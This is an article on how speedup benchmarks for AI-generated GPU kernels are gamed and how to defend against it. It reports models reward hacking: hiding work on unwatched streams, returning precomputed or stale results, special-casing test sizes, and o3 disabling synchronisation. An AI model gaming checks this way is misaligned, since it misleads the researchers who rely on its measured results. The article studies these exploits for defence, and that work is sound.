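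Shipilëv, a Java performance engineer, gives an example in his series *JVM Anatomy Quarks*. His test adds two numbers and ignores the sum. The compiler removes the addition, leaving only the benchmark tool's own loop, which checks whether time is up and increases its count of completed operations by one. The tool therefore counts additions that never happened and calculates an average time for them.

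The tool, JMH, prevents this by passing each result to an object called a Blackhole. *Class Blackhole*, its documentation, explains that the object "consumes" the value and gives the compiler no information about whether anything uses it later, so the compiler has to keep the calculation. The code that consumes the sum takes longer than the addition. Shipilëv measured about 3.3 nanoseconds per operation with the original Blackhole and about 1.0 with a newer version, in which the compiler itself protects the value and adds no code. More than two thirds of the first figure was therefore time spent observing the result. An evaluator can't simply subtract this overhead because it differs between types of value, as OpenJDK's *JDK 8259316* notes.

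Google's *User Guide* for its C++ benchmark library describes a similar function, DoNotOptimize, which forces a result into memory or a processor register. It also warns that the compiler may still remove the calculation if it can work out the result in advance. In its example, the benchmark always passes zero to a function that adds 42 to its input. The compiler replaces the whole call with the number 42, and DoNotOptimize stores that number on every pass. Forcing the program to produce a result therefore doesn't show that it did the calculation during the timed run. The benchmark also needs inputs whose values the compiler can't work out in advance.

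### Why a GPU clock can stop too early

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a GPU. The main program launches it by placing it in a queue and then carries on without waiting for it to finish, so the timing code has to synchronise before it stops the clock.

There are two common ways to time a GPU kernel. One is to read the main processor's clock, launch the kernel, wait for the GPU to finish and read the clock again. Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, points out that this also measures some of the time spent on the launch. The other is to use CUDA events, time stamps that the GPU records in its own queue. (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs.) The main program still has to wait before it reads the stamps, but the launch hardly affects the difference between them.

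Suppose the reference takes 3 ms, the new kernel takes 2 ms on the GPU, and the launch takes 0.01 ms. The table shows what a harness reports if it times the reference correctly but times only part of the new kernel's work.

| What the clock covers | Measured time | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and all GPU work | 2.01 ms | 1.5 |
| Launch and a quarter of the GPU work | 0.51 ms | 5.9 |
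| Launch only | 0.01 ms | 300 |

In the last row, the reported speedup would still be 300 if the kernel took 20 ms, almost seven times as long as the reference. The error in the middle row is harder to notice because a speedup of 5.9 is believable. If the harness waited for neither program to finish, it would divide one launch time by the other and report a speedup of about 1 for every kernel.

Errors in the reference time can also distort a reported speedup. In *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, by the AI company Jan, the first run of a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds, mostly because the computer was loading library code, and the second took 22.4. A harness that used the first run as the reference and the second as the new program would report a 124-fold speedup for identical code. Running both programs a few times before timing them prevents this.

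### Work on a stream the timer does not watch

A GPU program can queue jobs in several *streams*. Jobs in the same stream run in order, but different streams can run at the same time. A CUDA event is recorded in one stream, so it marks only when the GPU reached the event in that stream.

KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 programs that models try to speed up, had a timer that could miss work done on a second GPU stream. Its harness recorded a start event on the main stream, ran the program, recorded an end event on the same stream and then waited for the whole GPU to finish, which was too late to affect the measured time. If a program moved its work to a second stream, the end event would be recorded almost immediately.

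In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used KernelBench to train a language model to write faster GPU code, with the measured speedup as its reward. In their first attempt, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) ran work on extra streams that the timer did not wait for, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18x. DeepReinforce, the team that built the system, calls these speedups "entirely fake" on its project page. The researchers fixed the timer by making it wait for all of the program's streams before recording the end event. The final system had a mean speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x.

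The fall from 18 to 3.12 may not be due to the timing error alone, because the first figure comes from an early training run and the second from the finished system, which also had other safeguards. If 18 is an arithmetic mean and the 168 unaffected programs averaged 3.12, the false speedups on the other 82 must have averaged roughly 48.

Even the corrected mean depends heavily on a few programs. The largest speedup in the final results is 120, which contributes 120/250, or 0.48, to the mean of 3.12. A single false speedup of 1,000 would add 4 to the mean. It would hardly change the median, so the median is a better guide to the speedup for a typical program.

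These figures also depend on the choice of reference. In an online discussion of *CUDA-L1*, a reader questioned the benchmarking method. The developers replied that they had fixed the synchronisation problem in their public code and added comparisons with faster versions of the reference programs. The conference version of *CUDA-L1*, presented at ICLR 2026, gives the same mean and median but specifies that they are "against default baselines".

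Repeating the measurement would not have revealed the hidden streams. Li and colleagues timed each program for up to half an hour during training, discarded results that varied too much, and repeated any measurement showing a speedup of more than 3x on a second GPU. These steps remove random noise, but a timer that measures the wrong stream gives nearly the same false time on every run and GPU. They also had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the code after any large jump in reward. It detected more than 60% of the exploits but still missed many.

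A correct output doesn't rule out work that the timer missed either. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a kernel that runs outside the timed stream. If the timer waits only for the default stream, it measures little more than the launch, and the calculation may still finish before the harness compares the output with the reference. The harness therefore has to wait for the whole GPU to finish before stopping the clock, then check the output immediately.

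Waiting for the whole GPU to finish covers only jobs that have already reached it. A program can start a background thread on the CPU that launches the kernel later. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found agents doing this in *SOL-ExecBench*, a GPU benchmark from NVIDIA, so their harness also monitors the number of threads. They also ban multiple streams. This rules out some legitimate optimisations, but they accept that because large kernels of the kind used in language models typically gain little from multiple streams.

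Programs can also interfere with the timer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes an example from June 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 disabled synchronisation and returned an answer that the scorer had already calculated, which made its kernel look almost infinitely fast. Lin and colleagues compare the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after each run to see whether the program has replaced them. *RealisticTritonBench* runs the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

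### Results computed before or after the timed run

GPU programs normally return a *tensor*, an array of numbers. Lin and colleagues found agents whose programs returned an object that resembled a tensor but didn't calculate its values until the harness compared it with the reference, after timing had stopped. The program did calculate the right answer, but the measured time included almost none of that work.

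The harness can solve this problem by forcing the result to be computed before the clock stops, much as a Blackhole does in Java. It can require an ordinary tensor and reject anything else. Lin and colleagues check for the exact type because a modified tensor type could carry its own comparison function and postpone the work until the harness called that function.

A program can also do the work before the timing starts. CUDA can record a series of GPU jobs as a *graph* and replay it later, which reduces the overhead of launching them. In one submission, the recording used a stream that the kernel's own library had not been set to use, so the kernel ran once during the recording and wrote the correct results into the output memory, but never became part of the graph. The submission passed the correctness check even though the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues list this as an exploit,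 though a programmer could easily do the same thing by accident.

To catch such a program, the harness should change the input and clear the output memory before each timed run, then check the new output as soon as the clock stops. An empty replay leaves the memory blank, and an old result will be wrong for the new input.

### One call that does the work of fifteen

Some harnesses time a series of calls together and divide by the number of calls. This is convenient for short kernels, but it lets a program combine work that should be done separately for each call. *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, a change nataliakokoromyti proposed to the reference-kernels repository of the programming community GPU MODE, describes this exploit on a matrix multiplication task. A submission can do the work for all 15 of the harness's calls in one launch and return stored results for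 the other 14, which makes the reported time about a fifteenth of the actual time per call.

Suppose a call takes 150 microseconds on its own, and a single launch that processes 15 inputs takes about the same because the GPU has spare capacity. Dividing that time by 15 gives 10 microseconds per call. This is a fair measure of throughput for a user who has 15 inputs ready at once, but it is badly misleading for a user with only one, who still waits 150 microseconds for the result.

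The proposed repair is to time each call separately. In this example, that would give one time of about 150 microseconds and 14 close to zero, which anyone looking at the individual times would notice. But their average would still be the false 10 microseconds, and their median would be close to zero. The harness therefore also has to create each input just before its call, so that the program can't do the work in advance. According to the contributor, an earlier repair that copied and shuffled the inputs was not enough.

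Timing calls separately also causes problems when kernels are very short, because the launch can take up much of the measured time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, reports that dozens of tasks ran for only microseconds on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. One, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 13 microseconds. If 5 of those were launch time, a kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would take 9 microseconds, and its speedup would appear as 1.4 instead of 2. The developers enlarged the inputs until this task took 6.97 ms, which makes the launch time negligible. They aimed for 1 to 15 ms on all tasks in the benchmark's first two levels.

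### Comparing a time with the hardware's limits

Evaluators can calculate the minimum time a task can take, even though they can't anticipate every way of misleading a timer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence does this for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100 in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number.

Each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the number of operations is

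2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion, or 137 GFLOP.

According to its specifications, the H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion such operations a second (990 TFLOP/s). The calculation therefore takes at least 137 billion / 990 trillion seconds, or about 0.138 ms.

The GPU also has to read both input matrices from its main memory and write the result back. The three matrices contain 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, moving them takes about 0.03 ms. The GPU can move data and calculate at the same time, so the limit is the larger of the two times, not their sum:

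T_limit = max(operations / peak calculation rate, bytes / peak memory rate) = 0.138 ms.

If a harness reports 0.01 ms for this task, something must be wrong, even if nobody can find the fault in the code. The limit assumes perfect use of the hardware and no launch time, so real kernels should be slower. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends investigating even a time that exactly matches the limit. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that exploits in GPU programming competitions, including some with physically impossible scores, got past the verifier.

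The test can't detect a false time that is still physically possible. Let T be the true time and h the share of it that the clock misses. The harness reports (1 − h)T, which stays above the limit as long as

h ≤ 1 − T_limit/T.

If a kernel's true running time on this task is 0.5 ms, 72% of that time could go unmeasured without the kernel failing the test. Its reported speedup would then be 3.6 times its true value. Less time can go unmeasured when a kernel's true time is closer to the limit, so the test works better on well-optimised kernels than on slow ones.

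The test can also flag a legitimate result, because a correct program may avoid most of the operations. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on one diagonal. The reference program carries out the full multiplication. The CUDA-L1 system instead multiplied each row by a single number, which gave the same answer 64 times faster. If one of the 4096 × 4096 matrices above were diagonal, this method would need about 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. Reading the other matrix and writing the result would take about 0.02 ms, so a correct kernel could run well below the 0.138 ms limit, which applies only to programs that carry out the full multiplication.

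Caching can cause a similar false alarm. The memory limit assumes that all data comes from the GPU's main memory, but some of it may remain in a faster cache after one run, so a second run on the same data could be faster than the limit without skipping any work. The test also checks only the new program's time, so it would not reveal a reference that was far too slow, such as Jan's first run.

### What SOL-ExecBench adds

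Lin and colleagues built SOL-ExecBench around such limits, which engineers call "speed of light" (SOL) bounds. The benchmark runs 235 problems, taken from 124 AI models, on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. Each problem has a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A tool called SOLAR works out the problem's operations and data movement from that program, then calculates a minimum time with the formula above.

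The limit also forms part of the score. If T_k is the kernel's measured time, T_b the time of an already optimised baseline and T_SOL the limit, the score for a correct kernel is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)].

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and an incorrect kernel scores 0. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 50/(25 + 50), or 0.67.

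This score measures something different from speedup. When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimising agent on the benchmark, speedup over PyTorch barely correlated with distance from the limit (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A program could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time. A large speedup may therefore be genuine if the reference is slow, and a harness that flags results by speedup alone will raise false alarms.

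The formula stops making sense below the limit; in the example, a reported time of 25 microseconds would give a score of 2. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to review both the kernel and the calculated bound, because either could be wrong. SOLAR uses only tensor shapes, not values, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts that depend on repeated or structured data. Power limits and overheating can also slow a GPU, which raises the true minimum above the calculated one, so a false time can fall between the two without being flagged.

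Hidden work can still raise the score without breaching the limit. A kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5 in the example. If the timer misses 30% of that time, the harness reports 70 microseconds and a score of 0.71, which looks ordinary. The benchmark therefore also relies on its timing procedure, which fixes the GPU's clock speed, runs each kernel 10 times before timing it, and then times 50 runs in each of three trials. Before every timed run, the harness clears the cache and copies the inputs to new memory addresses.

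Copying the input to new addresses stops a program from recognising it by location, but the numbers are the same, so a program could still recognise it by content. Lin and colleagues use a language model to look for such code before the run, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline.

While the optimising agent worked on the problems, 14.5% of its submissions were flagged as exploits. The figure covers every kind of exploit, including stored results and reduced numerical precision, so the share flagged for exploiting the timer can be no higher. Some of the flags may be false alarms, and some exploits may have been missed.

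*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend NPUs (processors designed for AI calculations), gives a submission credit for speed only if the harness can observe its kernel running on the NPU. This requirement could catch some false times above the limit. A program could satisfy it by running a trivial kernel of its own while an existing library does the real work, so the harness also checks that the measured work comes from the submitted kernel.

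## Fast programs that skip the computation and still pass the tests

Even an accurate timer gives a misleading speedup if the program does less work than the task requires. KernelBench therefore compares a new program's output with the reference program's output before it counts the speed. It can't test every possible input. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), it draws five random inputs, all with the same shape (the number of rows and columns) and number format.

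The two outputs rarely match exactly, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order and each addition involves rounding. PyTorch's comparison function therefore accepts an output x in place of the reference value y if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|,

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. If both are 0.001 and the reference value is 2, any output from 1.997 to 2.003 passes. If the reference value is close to zero, the absolute tolerance does nearly all the work, and an output of exactly zero passes too.

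A pass shows only that the output memory held roughly the right numbers for five similar inputs. The new program may not have calculated them, and its method may fail on other inputs.

### An old result in reused memory

Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the group behind KernelBench, lists a program that computes nothing among the common exploits. The exploit works because PyTorch reuses GPU memory. The reference program writes its result to a block of memory, and when the harness no longer needs that block, PyTorch can give it to the next program that requests the same amount. If that program uses the block for its output but writes nothing to it, the harness reads the reference program's old result there and accepts it.

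Evaluators can test for this fault with a program that requests an output block and returns it untouched. A null agent that returned an empty answer would not reveal it. The harness can prevent the exploit by running the new program before the reference, or by filling free memory with a value that can't pass. The special value "not a number" is better for this than zero, because it fails the comparison with any ordinary number, while some correct outputs are zero or close to it.

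### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI published speedups that depended partly on a memory exploit. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which language models translate PyTorch programs into GPU code and then repeatedly modify the fastest versions. The paper reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186 and 1.34x on all 250. It reported speedups of 50x or more for a few operations.

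Outside analysts could not verify the speedups, and within days Sakana issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that, in a number of cases, "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness," as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and said it had made the harness more robust. The company already knew about the risk, because it had thrown out early results in which the system reused the output of a previous PyTorch run.

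In a later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the false speedups were between 50x and 120x. These figures don't correct the original 1.52x, because the newer system used different models. Cheating may not explain the whole drop, because KernelBench's known flaws include slow reference programs, which an honest program can also beat.

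One of Sakana's largest speedups, about 57x, may have been genuine. It was for diagonal-matrix multiplication, which CUDA-L1 legitimately made 64 times faster.

Sakana also released an archive of the system's kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own results with that archive on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive labelled correct. If it exploited the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

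### Kernels that never run

Stanford Scaling Intelligence also lists programs that contain a newly written kernel but never call it and use PyTorch instead. Their output is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can write a working kernel.

Such programs are a particular problem in training, where a model learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, train models to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPUs. Their reward for each attempt is

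R = C + C × min(speedup, 3),

where C is 1 if the program passes the correctness test and 0 otherwise. A copy of the reference program has a speedup of about 1 and earns 2. A genuine kernel that is 1.2 times as fast earns 2.2, so the extra reward for doing the task is small. A false speedup of 100 earns 4, the same as a genuine speedup of 3. The cap keeps one false result from dominating the training, but cheating still pays better than a modest improvement.

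An earlier system, AutoTriton, gave no reward to code without the marker that identifies a Triton kernel. A program can satisfy that rule by including a kernel it never calls. Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of AutoTriton's programs for KernelBench's simplest tasks still exploited the test. In another of their examples, the program never called its kernel and also skipped the real computation in "training mode", a PyTorch setting that was on by default.

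Liu and colleagues' own check records which Triton kernels run, in both training mode and evaluation mode, and marks a program incorrect if none does. To measure its effect, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model once with the check and once without it, then applied the check when scoring both models' programs. Otherwise, the model trained without it would have received credit for the exploits it had learned. They conclude that the check helps make long training runs possible.

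With the check in place, the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch rose steadily, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 training steps. The model had learned to write a kernel for one easy step, such as a sum, and leave the rest to PyTorch. Similarly, on tasks that combine several operations, 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs were at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

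Liu and colleagues therefore added profiling data, which show the time spent in each kernel, to the reward. This was meant to encourage work on the slowest parts of a program.

### A speedup of 374 for returning the input

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Stanford, tested seven recent models on KernelBench. Each model wrote five programs per task without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. The programs ran on NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

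OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the program with the highest speedup, 374x. The program was supposed to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the input had 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test, the program returned it without calculating anything. For any other size, it ran a kernel that computed ReLU.

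This shortcut would have failed on inputs drawn from a normal distribution, since about half of them would be negative. Stanford Scaling Intelligence describes normally distributed inputs as KernelBench's default, but the code for this task draws them from between 0 and 1. The group has also added an option to draw inputs from several distributions, but two of these produce only positive numbers, so the shortcut would still pass whenever the harness chose one of them.

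Zhang and colleagues instead ran every program on four fixed versions of the inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01 and multiplied by −1. A program had to pass on all four, but they timed it only on the unchanged inputs. The negated inputs exposed the ReLU shortcut and caused more failures than any other version.

A program could also fail without skipping work. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is correct, but when both terms are large and nearly equal, rounding errors can exceed the difference between them. The kernel passed on the original inputs but was off by up to 0.236 when those inputs were multiplied by 3.

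### Why GPT-5.5's average fell below 1

Under the standard procedure, GPT-5.5's programs had an average speedup of 1.43 over PyTorch. Under the new one it was 0.88, so they took about 14% longer than PyTorch. None of the other six models did better.

Most of the fall came from a faster reference. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices much faster with slightly less precision. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard procedure leaves it off, so a new program could look fast just by turning it on. Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the reference as well.

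KernelBench has three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete model architectures. On Level 2, the faster reference reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then reduced it to 0.85. On Level 1, where many operations involve no matrix multiplication, the hidden tests reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then reduced it to 0.90. The hidden tests had their largest effect on Level 1, but even there the faster reference lowered the average more (23%, against 15%).

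These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a single extreme result. If one task in 100 has a false speedup of 374 instead of a true speedup of 1, the geometric mean rises by a factor of

374^(1/100) ≈ 1.06.

Even so, the ReLU program alone could explain more than a third of the effect of the hidden tests on Level 1.

The faster reference alone affected 53 of the 250 tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 29, and both together affected 6. Of the 29, 26 were on Level 1. Those 29 tasks (11.6%) are not the rate at which any model cheats, because a task counts if even one of the seven models was affected, and because some of the failures were numerical errors like the one above.

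Zhang and colleagues also repeated the study in BF16, a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast matrix hardware by default. GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 2 was 1.63, so the model can write code that is genuinely faster than PyTorch. But it solved 84.5% of Level 2 tasks correctly, down from 99%.

### Invalid output within the tolerance

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a program that passed although its output was meaningless. Wafer, a company that builds agents for GPU programming, ran its agent on a KernelBench task that ends with softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. The agent's kernel ran in 0.020 ms, with a reported speedup of 104.89x.

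The kernel needed 65,792 bytes of a small, fast memory on AMD's MI300X, 256 bytes more than the hardware limit. The version of AMD's software in use launched the kernel anyway, without an error. It read and wrote invalid memory and returned meaningless numbers.

Those numbers passed because the correct values were tiny. Each row had 16,384 shares, so a typical one was 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. The absolute tolerance was 0.001, about 16 times as large, so a program that returned only zeros would probably have passed too.

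Wafer's engineers investigated because the speed implied more calculations per second than the chip can perform. The kernel passed their existing checks again. They then added a check that runs the kernel several times on the same inputs and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. The kernel failed because the contents of the invalid memory changed between runs. A newer version of AMD's software also blocks the kernel from launching.

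This looks more like an accident than reward hacking, which is Wafer's term for it. The agent's main array fitted the limit exactly, and the agent apparently left two small arrays out of its count by mistake.

A stricter tolerance would have helped here, but it can also distort results. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved correctly fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because the stricter rule mostly rejected kernels that add up long lists of numbers, which have the largest legitimate rounding differences and happened to be slow. Since the average covers only correct programs, it has the same weakness as correct-over-valid, and readers need to see the share of correct programs next to it.

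### Errors that appear only at certain sizes

*The Correctness Illusion* examines a different gap in testing, the use of inputs with a fixed shape. The study uses 24 small kernels, 15 of them correct and nine with planted errors of a kind language models make. A new test harness varied the size and number format of the inputs and compared the outputs with a more precise calculation. It accepted all 15 correct kernels and rejected all nine faulty ones. With one more correct kernel and one more faulty one added, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

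One faulty kernel calculates softmax in blocks of fixed size and fills unused places with 0 instead of minus infinity. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, each output should be 1/3, but the extra 0 counts as a fourth entry and each output becomes 1/4. The error disappears when the row fills the block exactly. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with random sizes and none of 10 with regular sizes such as 256.

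At that failure rate, five tests with random sizes would all miss the error only about 6% of the time, since (17/30)⁵ ≈ 0.06. Five tests at one regular size would always miss it, no matter how much the values varied.

Other parts of the study are less convincing. Some planted errors, such as a missing factor of 1/2 in an operation called GELU, affect inputs of every size. The study attributes their passing to loose tolerances, but leaving out the 1/2 doubles every output, and a tolerance of 0.001 should reject that on ordinary inputs. Because the errors were planted, the study also doesn't measure how often real models make such mistakes.

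### Programs tuned to the measured settings

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied programs that usually give the right answer but are fast only under the conditions of the test. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography on an Apple M1 Pro. In each round, a model received the current program's speed under several settings and proposed a new version, which replaced the old one if it scored higher. After the last round, Gallego tested the highest-scoring program on a setting not used in the search.

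In 53 cases, the final program was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting program under the measured settings. In 16 of these (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the new setting, where ten programs were slower than the starting program, four were about equally fast, and two gave wrong results. The exact count is uncertain because some of the differences are only a few percent and Gallego measured each program once under the new setting.

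Gallego examined the cause in each case:

| Cause | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured setting, slow elsewhere | 9 | Speedup of 8.14 when measured, 0.90 under the new setting |
| Wrong result outside the measured settings | 2 | Speedup of 36.5 when measured, incorrect under the new setting |
| Method suited only to the measured data or sizes | 3 | Speedup of 6.87 when measured, 1.02 with differently distributed data |
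| No room for improvement under the new setting | 2 | Old and new programs both close to the hardware's limit |

The last two programs have no real weakness, so the share that do is 14 of 53, or 26%. Nobody had told the models to exploit the test. They saw speeds only for the measured settings and improved the code for those.

The instructions for three tasks mistakenly revealed the new setting, and four winning programs contained a separate branch written for it. These programs passed the final test and count as successes in the 30% figure. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the runs, all four branches disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's speedup under the new setting fell from 2.31 to 0.68. A hidden test therefore loses much of its value if a model can learn or guess what it contains.

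### When specialisation is legitimate

Fast GPU code often depends on knowing the size of its input. In one KernelBench task, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop for exactly 64 channels, which lets the compiler plan the whole calculation in advance, and achieved a 2.2x speedup. The program would give wrong results with more than 64 channels. Zhang and colleagues accept this as normal practice, so their hidden tests change the values but never the shapes. The instructions in Gallego's tasks require a program to handle any setting, so the same loop would be an error there.

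Whether a specialised program is legitimate therefore depends on which inputs the task covers. The program must give the right answer for all of them, and if it is fast only for some, the speedup should be claimed only for those. In Gallego's example of acceptable specialisation, Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each of three announced settings and tuned all three equally well. The improvement carried over to the new setting.

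Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 programs that still beat PyTorch under their stricter procedure. Both reviewers flagged the same six. The researchers judged two of these to be legitimate specialisation, including the loop for 64 channels, and four (0.9% of the 453) to be exploits. The true number could be higher, because one reviewer alone flagged eight more programs with incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance.

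It could also be lower, since one of the four is debatable. The task is to calculate a running product along rows of 32,768 numbers. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for the number format and turns into zero within about 150 steps. GPT-5.5's program fills the output with zeros first and stops when the product reaches zero, so it does less than 1% of the multiplications. This gives the right answer for nearly all inputs, because zero times any ordinary number is zero, and it fails only if an infinity or an undefined value comes later in the row. However, the 4.3x speedup depends on test inputs whose product reaches zero quickly.

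In three other tasks, a program can skip the computation and still be correct for *every* input. One of them replaces all positive numbers with zero and then all negative numbers with zero, so the result is always zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on all three and got speedups of 71, 34 and 235. These would raise the geometric mean speedup over 100 tasks by about 14% compared with three speedups of 1. The programs are correct, but they show only that the model can simplify a formula, not that it can write a fast kernel. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks.

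### What the defences catch

No single defence covers all of these cases, as the table shows.

| Defence | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Varied input values | ReLU program that returns its input | Padding error in softmax |
| Varied input sizes | Padding error in softmax | ReLU program, which takes the shortcut only at the test size |
| Repeated runs on identical input | Wafer's kernel | Wrong answers that are the same every time |
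| Filling memory before a run | Old results left by the reference | Any program that writes its own output |
| Recording which kernels ran | Kernels that are never called | Kernels that do only a trivial part of the work |
| Static checks of the code | Known exploits | New exploits, and code without a suspicious condition |

The last entry is from Gallego's study. Opus 4.7 rewrote a small routine that the program used three times under the measured setting and 15 times under the new one. The speedup was 2.10 under the measured setting and 0.34 under the new one. The code contains no line that tests for the setting, so only a measurement could reveal the problem.

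Some defences also reject good programs. Requiring identical outputs rules out kernels whose threads add numbers in a varying order, because the rounding then differs slightly between runs. Language models that review code also make mistakes. In Sakana's later paper, the reviewers for compilation, memory and numerical errors were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, and the researchers had tuned each on only 30 kernels. That accuracy may be good enough to decide which programs to test first, as Sakana does, but not to replace the test.

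Baslak and colleagues built KernelGuard to catch exploits and used it in three public programming competitions for AMD GPUs, where participants could read the evaluation code. KernelGuard applies rules written by experts, rejects physically impossible times and uses a language model to look for exploits. When the model flags an exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes a new fixed rule, which takes less compute to apply and is easier to inspect. Exploits made up 3.45% of submissions before KernelGuard (4,889 of 141,800) and 0.37% afterwards (152 of 40,998).

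The ninefold fall is encouraging, but it is a difference between two periods rather than between two similar groups. Participants may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, or a few persistent agents may have submitted many of the early exploits. The second figure also leaves out any exploits that nobody has recognised yet.

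## Building a harness that records and accounts for every output

Many of the faults described so far went unnoticed because the harness had discarded the information that would have revealed them. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes such a case from ordinary software. An automatic gate that tested a monitoring system's fault detectors before each release reported "PASS" for about two weeks. Yet on the run Jeon examined, it had carried out neither of its two false-alarm checks and only six of its eight consistency checks. The other checks ended in errors because a database in the test environment was not ready. The gate dropped them and counted violations only among the rest.

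Jeon repaired the gate by adding a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and by comparing the number of checks that ran with the number in the test definitions. The next build failed because of the missing checks that the gate had been ignoring. An evaluation harness can work the same way. The design below follows the order of a run.

### Before the run

The evaluator first fixes the list of items and the checks that apply to each one. Jeon takes the expected number of checks from the test definitions, because a hard-coded number goes out of date when someone adds a test. A published benchmark has a fixed size, so the harness should also compare its item count with that size. If a download of SecEval's 2,189 questions stopped at 1,900, a harness that took its expected count from the downloaded list would not detect the missing 289.

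Before seeing any results, the evaluator also states how non-answers will count. Otherwise it is tempting to report the higher of two defensible scores, such as 70.6% rather than 60% in the 200-item example above.

The last decision is the minimum acceptable coverage. Suppose missing verdicts count as wrong, model A scores 80% and model B scores 77%. A's lead on these items is certain only if B lacks verdicts on less than 3% of them, so 95% coverage would not be enough. The threshold should apply to each section of a test as well as to the whole, because a set of 200 checks could lose both of the false-alarm checks in Jeon's example and still have 99% coverage.

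### During the run

The harness saves the raw output before scoring it, and the checks read the saved copy, so they also confirm that the copy is usable. Jeon once stored database copies that had plausible sizes and matched their recorded hashes (digital fingerprints of a file), but none of them would load.

For each item and check, the harness keeps one record with three possible values, as Xu recommends: the check fired, it ran without firing, or it did not run. A check fires when it finds a fault, so a scorer fires on a wrong answer. The harness also records "did not run" when a grader replies without a readable verdict, because the item has no verdict. The record therefore needs to include a reason, and Inspect's reason codes already separate failures of the model, the grader and the scorer.

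No check should have a default score. Every record should start as "did not run", and only the check should be able to change it. The code that reads the records should also not treat a missing result as a pass. One rule in Jeon's gate failed only if a result was false. When no checks had completed, the result was an empty value, which is not equal to false, so the gate passed. The repaired rule requires the result to be true.

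Before the run, the harness lists every (item, check) pair in the test definitions. It also sets the rule for how a missing verdict affects the score and the lowest acceptable coverage. It then creates a record for each pair, initially marked "did not run" with the reason "never started".

DURING THE RUN
  for each item:
      output, error = run the model
      save output and error to storage
      for each check on the item:
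          if error:
              record[item, check] = DID NOT RUN, error
          else:
              record[item, check] = result of check on saved output
              (FIRED, RAN WITHOUT FIRING, or DID NOT RUN + reason)

AFTER THE RUN
  outputs, errors = complete outputs and errors in storage
  for each check:
      count scored, unscored and never started in record
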